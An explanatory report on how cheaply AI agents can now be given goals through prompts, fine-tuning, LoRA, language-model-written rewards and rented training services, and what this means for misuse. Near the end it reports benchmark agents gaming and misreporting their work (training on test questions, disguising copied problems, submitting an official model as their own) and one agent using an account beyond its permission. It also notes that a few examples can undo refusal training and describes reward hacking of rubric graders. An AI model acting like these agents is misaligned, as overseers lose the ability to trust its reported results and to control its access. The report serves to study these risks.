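# Misuse when anyone can cheaply give an AI agent a goal

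## What it takes to give an AI agent a goal

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and reacting to the results. Its goal is whatever a person has made it pursue, such as fixing a bug, booking a flight or breaking into a company's network. Setting a goal used to require specialists, who wrote a program to score the agent's behaviour and then ran the training themselves. Now a typed sentence is often enough, and when it isn't, rented training can cost tens of dollars. This change helps people with harmful aims as well as everyone else, though how much it helps them depends on what else they need.

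### Models and agents

A model is a large neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), when the model makes a mistake on a training example, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance, and it repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The resulting behaviour is stored in the weights rather than written by hand, so anyone with a copy of the weights has, for practical purposes, a copy of the model.

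Pre-training comes first and gives the model its broad knowledge of language, code and the world. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then shapes the model for use and takes much less computing. People who set objectives for agents today almost never pay for pre-training, because they start from a model that a large developer has already built.

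A model on its own only turns input into output. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in ordinary software called a scaffold or harness. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, lists the usual parts: a fixed text that frames the task (the system prompt), code that reads the model's requests for tools and carries them out, and code that extracts the final answer. The scaffold sends the model the task, the model replies with, say, a command, and the scaffold runs it and sends back the result. This cycle repeats until the task ends. Someone can therefore give an agent a goal either by writing it into the text that the scaffold sends or by training it into the model's weights.

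### Instructions, examples and rewards

Before language models, a learning agent's objective was defined mathematically. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the classical scheme, in which the agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number from a reward function, a rule or program that scores behaviour. Training adjusts the agent to maximise the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the r's are successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This method, called reinforcement learning, produced a program that played Atari games at human level in 2015.

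Giving an agent a new objective meant writing a new reward function, and Cao and colleagues call these "notoriously difficult to design". If the reward comes only at the end of a long task, the agent rarely reaches it and has little to learn from. If the designer adds smaller rewards along the way, the agent may learn to collect those and never finish the task. Designing a good reward function took knowledge of the domain and much manual trial and error. The designer also needed an environment for the agent to practise in, and enough computing power to run the agent through it many times.

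A person can now give an AI agent a goal in plain language, with little of the work this once took. Researchers who wanted a classical agent to obey language had to train it to interpret instructions before it could act on them. Large language models can already do this because their developers trained them on many tasks phrased as ordinary requests, and the skill carries over to requests that were not in the training. The user needs no training data beyond, at most, a few worked examples pasted into the prompt. The scaffold is ready-made and the provider supplies the computing power, so the user only needs to know how to describe the task clearly. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, describes prompted behaviour as easy to deploy but short-lived, and more costly as prompts grow. Prompting also leaves the model's trained habits in place, including any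 tendency to refuse requests.

Training on examples changes the model's habits. The developer collects inputs paired with the desired outputs, and training adjusts the model's weights until it reproduces the pattern. For an agent, the examples are trajectories, which record every action in a run through a task and its result. People once had to write or label most such examples by hand, and the standard method at the time retrained every weight in the model. Now a stronger model can supply the examples. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes fine-tuning on trajectories as having "a settled recipe" and cites AgentTuning and FireAct, two 2023 projects that trained small models on runs recorded from GPT-4. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have trained highly capable models this way on as few as 1,000 examples.

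The code for fine-tuning a model is available off the shelf, and the computing is cheap. *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025), a tutorial from Hugging Face, which hosts a large public library of models, budgets $15 to $40 for a full training run on a model with 3 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, mostly weights). The service it describes does not suit larger models. The expertise still needed is mostly judgement about data. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* warns that a model can learn the surface format of its examples without the reasoning, and *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* cites a case in which imitating an expert could make an agent worse.

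Developers still train agents against a reward, as in the classical scheme, but they start with a capable language model instead of a blank agent. In a common version, the model produces several answers to the same task, a grader (a program or another model) scores them, and training shifts the weights towards the answers that beat the group's average. The developer supplies tasks and a way of scoring, but no longer has to supply good answers. In a product announcement, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud-computing business, advertises such training to customers without deep machine-learning expertise. It says the training uses "a small set of prompts" and the scoring rule can begin as a plain-language description, though AWS is selling the service and may understate the difficulty. *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide for its customers, states that the model must already succeed at the task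 some of the time, because the method has nothing to reinforce at a success rate of 0%.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, either on a small set of examples or against a reward. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory because the training software has to store several extra numbers for each weight to track how it should change. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from a company that sells model training, estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model.

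Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this expense. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) starts from the hypothesis that even a complex model needs only a simple change to learn a new task. A model stores its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each original matrix W fixed and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is scaled by a constant and added to W. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

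A weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, and full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. With a LoRA rank of 16, training instead adjusts two smaller matrices, B (4,096 × 16) and A (16 × 4,096). Each has 65,536 entries, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the original count. The product of B and A is still a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, so the update can change every entry of W. It cannot change them all independently, because the rank limits how many separate patterns of change the update can combine.

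Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for further training of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. When they used rank 4 and adapted only some of the matrices, the file storing the result shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions would then take up about 354 gigabytes, including the original model, instead of 35 terabytes as full copies.

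Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of examples, but fell behind once the data exceeded what the added matrices could hold. In reward training on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The company attributes this to how little information a reward carries. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, scored right or wrong, yields at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 LoRA on a model of 8 billion parameters has about 3 million numbers to adjust.

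Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave weight matrices with very different structure, so two models that score equally on one task may still behave differently on others. For someone who wants an agent to pursue a single objective, equal scores on that task are probably enough.

### Refusals, and who holds the weights

Developers use the same methods to teach models to turn down harmful requests. This refusal training may give a model refusals to imitate or reward it for refusing. It changes how the model responds much more than what the model has learned. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training and that removing it later is difficult. A model that refuses to write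 malware may therefore still be able to write it, and further training can bring that ability back into use. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes an experiment in which training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than $0.20, had this effect.

Who can carry out such training depends on who holds the weights. Many leading models stay on the provider's computers, and customers reach them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The provider can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, filter inputs and outputs, and withdraw a model if problems emerge. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model and restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

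An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Developers often publish the weights but withhold the training data and code, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out. Once the weights are public, the developer loses the controls that a provider has over a hosted model. Users can switch off any filters that came with the model and train it further on their own machines, unmonitored. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

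Fine-tuning APIs sit between these arrangements. The customer sends examples or a grader, and the provider runs the training and keeps the weights on its own machines. OpenAI is closing its self-serve version. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Rented training for open-weight models has become easier to get. Thinking Machines opened its training service, Tinker, to general customers in December 2025, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it offered Kimi K2, which has one trillion parameters, among other models.

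### What deliberate misuse requires

To do harm with an AI agent, a person needs the intent, a model capable of the task, a model that will comply, and enough skill and money to put it to work. Being able to give an agent a goal cheaply affects some of these requirements much more than others.

When anyone can cheaply give an AI agent a goal, the skill and money needed for misuse change the most. For many tasks, especially those an agent can do entirely on a computer, people no longer need a reward function, a practice environment or a machine-learning team. But the skill that has become less necessary is directing an agent, and many crimes require other skills and supplies. For biological and chemical weapons, Bengio and colleagues judge it still difficult to assess how much material barriers hold people back. A cheaper training run does not lower those barriers.

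Some ways of giving an agent a goal also make it more likely to comply with harmful requests. A plain instruction doesn't change the model's refusal training, although users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Fine-tuning a model on a new objective can also overwrite its refusals. Nobody is in a position to prevent this with an open-weight model, but when a model is available only through an API, the provider decides whether to offer fine-tuning and what data to accept.

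Pre-training largely determines a model's capability. Fine-tuning a weaker model on a stronger model's output can transfer some of the stronger model's skill, but it cannot directly push beyond the best existing models, and reward training works only if the model already succeeds some of the time. What a person can make an agent do is therefore largely limited by the best model they can get. That limit is rising because developers keep releasing stronger open-weight models, which has little to do with cheap fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that put these models only 6 to 12 months behind the frontier.

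Intent to do harm is the one requirement that no training method supplies. Easier training could still bring in some people who would have lost interest in doing harm if they had to spend months learning to write reward functions. Training prices alone are not enough to estimate how many such people there are.

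## Turning a plain-language description into a training reward

Writing the reward function used to be the part of training that most needed an expert. A language model can now do much of that work, either by scoring a record of what an agent did against a written description or by writing a program that does the scoring. Neither method requires the user to write a formula, but the user still needs a way to tell whether the agent has succeeded.

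*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) uses the harmless example of teaching a robot dog to trot. In a trot, the legs move in diagonal pairs, front left with rear right, then front right with rear left. Many people can recognise a trot, but few could write a formula that rewards it.

### A language model as the scorer

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, used GPT-3 to score an agent's behaviour. The user describes the desired behaviour, or gives examples of it, once before training starts. The software builds a prompt containing an explanation of the task, the user's description or examples, a record of what the agent did, and a question asking whether the behaviour fits. A short program turns GPT-3's answer into 1 or 0, and the learning algorithm uses that number as the reward. For the robot dog, the description would explain what a trot is,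 the record would list which feet touched the ground and when, and the question would be whether the dog trotted.

Kwon and colleagues tried this in three settings:

- In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. The agent learned to respond as a particular user would, for instance by rejecting any offer below 30% of the money. The prompt contained ten labelled examples, or one example with a short explanation.
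- In matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, each combination of moves has fixed payoffs. The prompt contained no examples, only an aim such as equal payoffs or the highest total.
- In DealOrNoDeal, the agent bargains with another program over books, hats and balls for up to 100 steps. The aim was a style of negotiating, such as stubborn or versatile, and the prompt conveyed it through three examples with explanations.

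The table gives the trained agents' average accuracy, measured against the behaviour the user wanted. In the matrix games, the comparison agent learned from GPT-3's answers to a prompt that left out the aim. In the other two settings, it learned from a small model trained on the same examples GPT-3 received.

| Setting | Comparison agent | Agent trained on GPT-3's scores | Agent trained on the true reward |
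|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| DealOrNoDeal | 33% | 80% | 84% |

In DealOrNoDeal, the small model would have needed hundreds more labelled examples to match GPT-3's accuracy as a scorer. But accuracy alone doesn't make a good scorer. Most of the agent's early attempts at the "versatile" negotiating style failed, so the small model could score them about as accurately as GPT-3 by almost always answering no. The agent trained on its scores almost never got a reward, so it did much worse than the one trained on GPT-3's scores.

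Kwon and colleagues also ran a pilot with ten people, who each chose a negotiating style (some made up their own, such as "polite") and labelled three examples of it. The participants rated the resulting agents 3.72 out of 5 on average for matching the style, compared with 1.56 for agents trained on reversed labels. The study was small and the reversed agents were a weak comparison, but these users got roughly the agent they wanted without defining the style precisely.

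The method's yes-or-no reward gives no credit for a near miss, and the researchers had to write code for each task to turn the agent's behaviour into text. Asking a language model for every score is also slow and expensive. Kwon and colleagues had a limited budget for queries, so in the two simpler settings they collected GPT-3's answers in batches and reused them. In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call querying a model at every training step computationally prohibitive. Sadikoglu and colleagues train a simulated dog for about 98 million steps to test a single reward function for trotting.

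### A language model as the author of reward code

When a language model writes a scoring program instead, a computer can run that program millions of times without consulting the model again. For the trot, the program might calculate this at every step:

reward = 1.0 × forward speed + 0.5 × agreement between diagonal legs − 0.1 × jerkiness

The numbers here are invented, but specialists used to choose such terms and weights by hand. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were sub-optimal.

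*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward code from a one-sentence instruction. GPT-4 also received an expert's outline of the simulated world, which listed its objects and the available measurements. The software ran the code and sent any error messages back to GPT-4 for correction, which cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. A standard learning algorithm then used the reward to train the robot. On 13 of 17 object-handling tasks, the generated rewards worked about as well as experts' rewards or better. Simulated robots also learned six movements for which no expert reward existed, including a backflip. The researchers judged these from video and reported success rates of 94% to 100%.

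After training, the user can watch a video of the robot and ask for changes in plain words. When Xie and colleagues told a four-legged robot to lie down, the instruction didn't specify which way up its body should be, so they added a sentence that did. In a block-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100%, though comments helped less when the first version of the code was poor. The people commenting saw only videos and learning curves, not the code, but they were the researchers themselves, so the experiment doesn't establish that a novice would do as well.

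Eureka, the system built by Ma and colleagues, automates the revisions as well:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 candidate reward programs.
2. The software trains a robot with each program that runs, then rates the robot on a separate measure of success.
3. GPT-4 receives the best program, along with figures showing how each term in it changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions.
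4. The cycle runs for five rounds, and the whole search runs five times for each task.

This makes up to 400 reward programs per task. The term-by-term figures help GPT-4 decide what to change. For example, if a dog's forward speed kept rising while the agreement between its diagonal legs stayed flat, GPT-4 could give the leg-agreement term more weight. On one group of nine tasks, leaving these figures out lowered the average score by 28.6%.

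Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. On 24 of the tasks, its rewards matched or beat those written by the researchers who designed them. Eureka performed worse with GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, but still reached the human level on most tasks in one group of nine.

Eureka had a simulator fast enough to train hundreds of robots and a benchmark that supplied the measure of success, advantages that many real tasks lack. It replaced the skill of turning that measure into a reward an agent can learn from, but someone still had to define success.

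### Improvements since Eureka

Later researchers cut the number of training runs. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that checks each revised reward on recordings of earlier attempts. If the reward doesn't generally score successful attempts above failed ones, the system skips the training run and requests new code. It makes one query in each of two rounds, while Eureka makes 16 in each of five. Its rewards matched or beat expert rewards on 10 of 12 tasks.

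Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, tried to remove the need for a ready-made measure of success. Their system starts from a written description of the robot and its goal. A language model proposes ways to measure success and writes three programs to apply them. These programs then vote on which reward is best. Even with GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, the best of ten runs matched or beat Eureka's best on most of the five tasks tested.

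The average run did worse than the simulator's original hand-written reward on every task, and so did Eureka's average run. Cardenoso and Caarls picked the best of the ten runs using measures they had defined themselves. A user without such measures wouldn't know which run to keep.

Liu and colleagues built MLREF to make the search more stable. It stores the useful parts of each reward program for reuse and returns to an earlier version when a round of changes makes things worse. Across two groups totaling 17 tasks, its average beat the best earlier system's by 25.2% in one group and 6.6% in the other, but it had the top score on only six tasks. MLREF used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model. When Liu and colleagues switched to the older GPT-4o, performance on three test tasks fell to 41% of the full system's. Better general-purpose models therefore account for a good part of the progress in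 this field.

Sadikoglu and colleagues worked on behaviour that is easier to recognise than to measure. For example, a robot dog rewarded for trotting forward can earn a high reward for speed while pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging the hind ones. In their system, ROOT, a second model reviews videos of the trained dog and describes what is wrong, and the system keeps a record of every earlier attempt. On a measure that combines balance, speed, leg coordination and smoothness, ROOT's simulated trot scored 86.8%, against 79.6% for Eureka and 78.1% for Text2Reward. The trot also worked on a real robot dog. Without the record of earlier attempts, average accuracy on three harder gaits fell from 51% to 11%. Human viewers preferred ROOT's versions of these gaits in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the gait.

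### How a score changes a model

A reward is only a number until a learning algorithm uses it to adjust the model's weights. For language models, a common choice is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train a second model, called a critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without the critic, which saves memory, and compares several attempts at the same task with one another. It gives each attempt an advantage:

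advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The robot systems above mostly used an older algorithm, but the arithmetic works for any task. Suppose the dog's four attempts at a trot score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5, so the attempts differ from it by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The squared differences average 0.05, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.224. Dividing each difference by 0.224 gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Some software divides the sum of squares by three instead of four, which gives advantages of about −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate.

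Training then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. For a language model, the attempts are written answers, and every word or word fragment in an answer gets the same advantage. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, the algorithm limits the gain from shifting a probability in one update and adds a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting version. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, describes both safeguards.

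Because GRPO compares attempts only with each other, scores of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 would produce the same advantages as the scores above. A scorer can be too harsh or too generous overall without harming training, as long as it gives better attempts higher scores than worse ones. If every attempt gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison, which is why training by reward can't start from a success rate of 0%.

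Training reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rare. If one attempt in eight succeeds and scores 1 while the others score 0, its advantage is about 2.65, compared with 1 for each success when four of the eight succeed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as a bias towards questions that the model gets right on nearly all of its attempts or wrong on nearly all of them. An occasional success can therefore be enough for an agent to start improving at a hard task.

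### Graders in commercial training

Commercial reinforcement fine-tuning combines these pieces for the customer. In the service OpenAI is now closing, the customer's grader can be a simple text comparison, a program, another language model with written instructions, or a weighted mixture of these. OpenAI's own example trains a model to answer questions about a company's security policy. Half of the score depends on choosing the right label, and the other half is GPT-4o's rating of the explanation, from 0 to 1, on a scale written in ordinary English. OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples. A grader rewards whatever its author specifies, which can include answering requests the model would normally refuse.

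OpenAI advises customers to choose unambiguous tasks, meaning ones where qualified experts, working separately from the same information, would agree on the answer. "Make the dog trot" meets this standard because people who know the gait would agree on whether the diagonal legs move together, but "Make the dog move gracefully" probably doesn't. If a grader's scores depend on taste or chance, GRPO still turns differences in those scores into advantages, and the model learns from noise. OpenAI also warns against tasks that a model can get right by guessing. A lucky answer gets the same reward as a well-reasoned one, so training reinforces the faulty reasoning that came before it.

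When no single answer is correct, developers often give the grader a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes this as standard practice for tasks whose answers a program can't verify. A rubric for the trot might award 5 points if diagonal legs land together, 3 for steady forward movement and 2 if no leg drags. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the points earned out of ten.

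### Vague descriptions and gamed graders

A description can fail because its author left something out. Someone who asks for a trot assumes it will use the hind legs, but a reward based mainly on speed doesn't require that. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* when they trained language models on medical and scientific questions. Even with a strong grader, the trained model's answers became more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who rated the answers without it preferred the original. Having a language model write the rubric doesn't solve this. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of poor answers that earned full marks on rubrics a model had generated directly from the question.

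A grader can also misapply a good rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of true quality, the grader's biases (such as a preference for long or flattering answers) and random error. Training responds only to the total, so it will exploit the biases if that is easier than improving quality. Under the trot rubric above, a dog that drags its hind legs should get 3 points out of 10. If the grader mistakes any forward movement for a trot, it adds 5 points and the reward becomes 0.8. Of the four attempts above, training would then reinforce the dragging dog's most.

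Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4o mini as the grader, and had three stronger models check the grader's decisions. At each checkpoint, they examined the criteria the grader had newly marked as met. The share that all three stronger models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The grader often gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or was merely on the right topic.

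A better grader, gpt-oss-120b, helped a lot. The rejected share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, and it didn't climb as training went on. The model costs much more to run than GPT-4o mini, but it is open-weight, so good grading isn't limited to large AI companies. *Rubric Dropout* offers a cheap partial remedy, leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step to make any one of them harder to exploit.

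Models that judge video make mistakes too. In Sadikoglu and colleagues' tests, one competing system's trot scored 0% on a measure of balance, speed, coordination and smoothness, yet such models rated it 3.94 out of 5 on average.

These failures affect people with harmful aims as much as anyone else. A rising score may mean only that the agent has learned to satisfy the grader. OpenAI tells customers to inspect the finished model's behaviour before they use it, but a person who doesn't understand the task may not be able to tell a competent result from one that only looks competent.

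### Goals that a computer cannot check

Training by reward takes many attempts, and something has to score each one. Thinking Machines' example run involved 320,000 attempts. If a program takes ten seconds to check an attempt, 100 computers can check them all in about nine hours. If each check takes a day of laboratory work, 100 laboratories would need almost nine years. Even a much smaller run, with 100 problems and eight attempts at each, would require 800 experiments for a single pass.

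Harmful aims differ greatly in how easily they can be turned into a training reward. A program can check within seconds or minutes whether an agent has broken into a practice computer system, then reset the system for the next attempt. Such a task gives a clear score that is hard to earn by guessing, which is what reward training needs. Making a biological or chemical weapon involves physical steps whose results software alone cannot check. Each attempt uses up materials and skilled labour, may endanger the people doing it, and could attract attention. Someone who could already run hundreds of such experiments would have overcome most of the practical barriers without the agent.

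A language model could grade written laboratory plans instead of real results, but training would then favour plans that look right to the grader, even if they wouldn't work. Mahmoud and colleagues found that models learned to exploit a weak grader even on questions where stronger models could spot the errors. For a new laboratory procedure, the only reliable check may be to do the experiment.

Deceiving people falls somewhere in between. An agent could practise cheaply on a language model that plays the victim, much as Kwon and colleagues' agent bargained with a fixed partner program. But the agent would learn what works on the model, and real people may respond differently.

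A good simulator can sometimes replace physical trials. Xie and colleagues moved skills from simulation to a real robot arm, and Sadikoglu and colleagues did the same with the trotting dog. Both relied on simulators that model the movement of solid bodies well. Training by reward is hard to do cheaply for a laboratory process that lacks a comparably accurate simulator. The model may still have relevant knowledge from pre-training, which a user can draw on by prompting or by training on examples. Neither method needs a score for every attempt.

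## Services and AI agents that run the training

Someone who has a set of examples or a reward still has to run the training. With a large model, this means spreading the work over many specialised chips and recovering when one fails. Companies now sell this as a service, and AI agents can do much of the rest, from collecting data to fixing the code.

### What a training service does

Customers of Tinker, the training service from Thinking Machines, supply examples, or tasks and a way to score them, and write a short program that sets out the training steps. The program runs on an ordinary laptop, while the company's chips hold the model and do the heavy calculation. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), customising a model before such services existed meant hiring an infrastructure team, finding chips, setting up software and debugging failed runs. The company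 has an interest in making the old way look hard, but the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* also attributes most of the engineering difficulty to these tasks.

The customer's program controls the training through a few commands. One sends a batch of data to the model and calculates how each trainable number should change. Another applies those changes. A third has the model write answers, which the customer's code can score, and a fourth saves the progress. By repeating these commands, the program can train the model on examples or against a reward. To switch models, the customer changes one name in the code.

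Thinking Machines Lab describes its training service on the overview page, *Tinker*, as "not a magic black box" that makes fine-tuning easy. The customer still chooses the data, the training method and the measure of success. Other companies divide the work similarly. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers to run the infrastructure for customers who write their own training program, and Prime Intellect, another rival, also rents out training on open-weight models.

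In November 2026, Tinker offered about two dozen models. The smallest had 4 billion parameters, and the largest, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 2.8 trillion. The list also included OpenAI's gpt-oss models and recent releases from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Customers pay by the token, which is a word or word fragment. Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* lists training prices from about $0.40 per million tokens for the smaller gpt-oss model to $32 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

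At these prices, training on examples is very cheap. Three passes through 1,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each come to 6 million tokens. That costs $2.64 on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and $192 on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Training against a reward costs more because the model must first write every attempt. Suppose a run has 320,000 attempts, as in the earlier mathematics example, and each is 1,000 tokens long. Writing the attempts and then training on them costs about $330 on Qwen3-8B and about $18,000 on Kimi K3.1 Pro, excluding the cost of the problems and any fee for a grader. An agent working on a long task can produce far more than 1,000 tokens per attempt, and the price rises in proportion.

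Customers pay extra for the convenience. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimates that training a small model on Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting the chips directly. Huynh was writing for Beam, a cloud-computing company, but the comparison is plausible because Tinker's price includes the engineering.

Customers can also keep what they have trained. Tinker uses only LoRA, so a training run produces just the added matrices, called an adapter. Thinking Machines Lab's *Downloading Weights* gives a single command for downloading the adapter. The customer can then merge it into a public copy of the original model to get a standalone model that runs without Tinker. From then on the company can't see how anyone uses the model, so any screening has to happen before the download.

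An adapter is useless without the model it modifies, so Thinking Machines has some control over models whose weights it hasn't published. When it released its own Inkling 2 Small on November 5, 2026, customers could train the model on Tinker immediately, but the company held back the weights. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), it planned to publish them a week later, after outside safety testing.

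### Agents in place of the engineer

Writing the training program still takes some skill, but AI agents do this kind of coding well. Thinking Machines publishes ready-made training recipes with documentation for coding agents. Nous Research's *RL Training* describes an agent that can set up reinforcement learning on Tinker through its own tools.

Thinking Machines has also shown its models running the whole training process. In one demonstration, which the website traeai reposted, a user asked the Inkling model to turn itself into one that never uses the letter "e". Inkling planned the training, wrote the test and the training data, trained a new version of itself through Tinker and switched to it. In another, Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a small Qwen model in 4 hours and 17 minutes for $426. According to the company, the Qwen model's prediction errors fell by about 15% on data it hadn't seen,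 the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026).

A company chooses its demonstrations, so they reveal little about how often agents succeed. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents systematically by giving each one a base model, which has been pre-trained but not post-trained, and telling it to raise the model's score on one benchmark. The agent had ten hours, internet access and one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip for AI work. It received no training data, starter code or suggested settings. It could run the benchmark to check its progress, but the rules forbade training on the test questions, altering the scoring code or substituting another model. A separate AI judge inspected each run, and any run that broke the rules on data or models received the base model's score.

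The test paired each of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with each of seven benchmarks, for 28 pairings. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short computer programs. The agent found a public dataset, wrote a LoRA training program and filtered out examples that resembled the benchmark's problems. Its first full attempt, on about 203,000 examples, timed out with less than four hours left. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, fixed an error caused by a missing file and used the remaining time for one more round. Gemma went from solving none of the problems to solving 37.3%.

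Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent, averaging 23.2% across all 28 pairings. The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which models are hard to improve. The untrained models scored 7.5%, and the official versions, which their developers had trained to follow instructions, scored 51.1%. Nearly all the agents relied on training from examples. Only Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, using GRPO as a second stage on some tasks that a program could check.

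Agents did best at training models for function calling, which means writing a request to a software tool in exactly the right form. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's official version scored 67%. Google built its version for general use, whereas the agent spent its ten hours on this one skill. In another run, SmolLM3-3B reached 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's official version.

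The 89% figure is somewhat uncertain. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on test questions in its function-calling runs, apparently because the public copy of the test is labeled "train". The judge should have reduced the score of any such run to that of the untrained model, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss violations. Later agents have reached similar scores, so the general finding looks sound.

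### Agents that break the rules

Rank and colleagues found other violations that are harder to explain as mistakes. The agent MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test and repeated them ten times so that the model it was training would memorise them. Claude Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from a test into its training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train one model, then submitted the official version as its own work.

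GPT-5.1 Codex Max also used an OpenAI account without permission. Rank and colleagues had given it access for scoring only, and about two and a half hours into the run the agent noted that it wasn't allowed to use the account to produce training data. After several failed training attempts, it did so anyway. The researchers suspect that the instruction was no longer in the text the agent could see.

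In a later group of agents, the judge flagged 23 cases of training on test data, 12 of them in Claude Opus 4.6's 84 runs. Rank and colleagues infer that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But capability alone doesn't explain the difference, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no violations.

Someone who has an agent train a model may therefore get one that passes the test but doesn't do the intended task, and may not notice if the agent also wrote the test.

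### Progress since March 2026

Agents in early 2026 often failed because they lacked know-how. For example, they might feed a model data in the wrong conversation format or lose track of which version they were supposed to test. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) wrote down what experienced engineers do and gave it to agents as workflows, rules and scripts. These cover preparing data, training, testing, and planning each round from a log of earlier rounds. With this help, GPT-5.4's average score on PostTrainBench rose from 23.2% to 26.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker model, gained more, from 12.1% to 19.6%.

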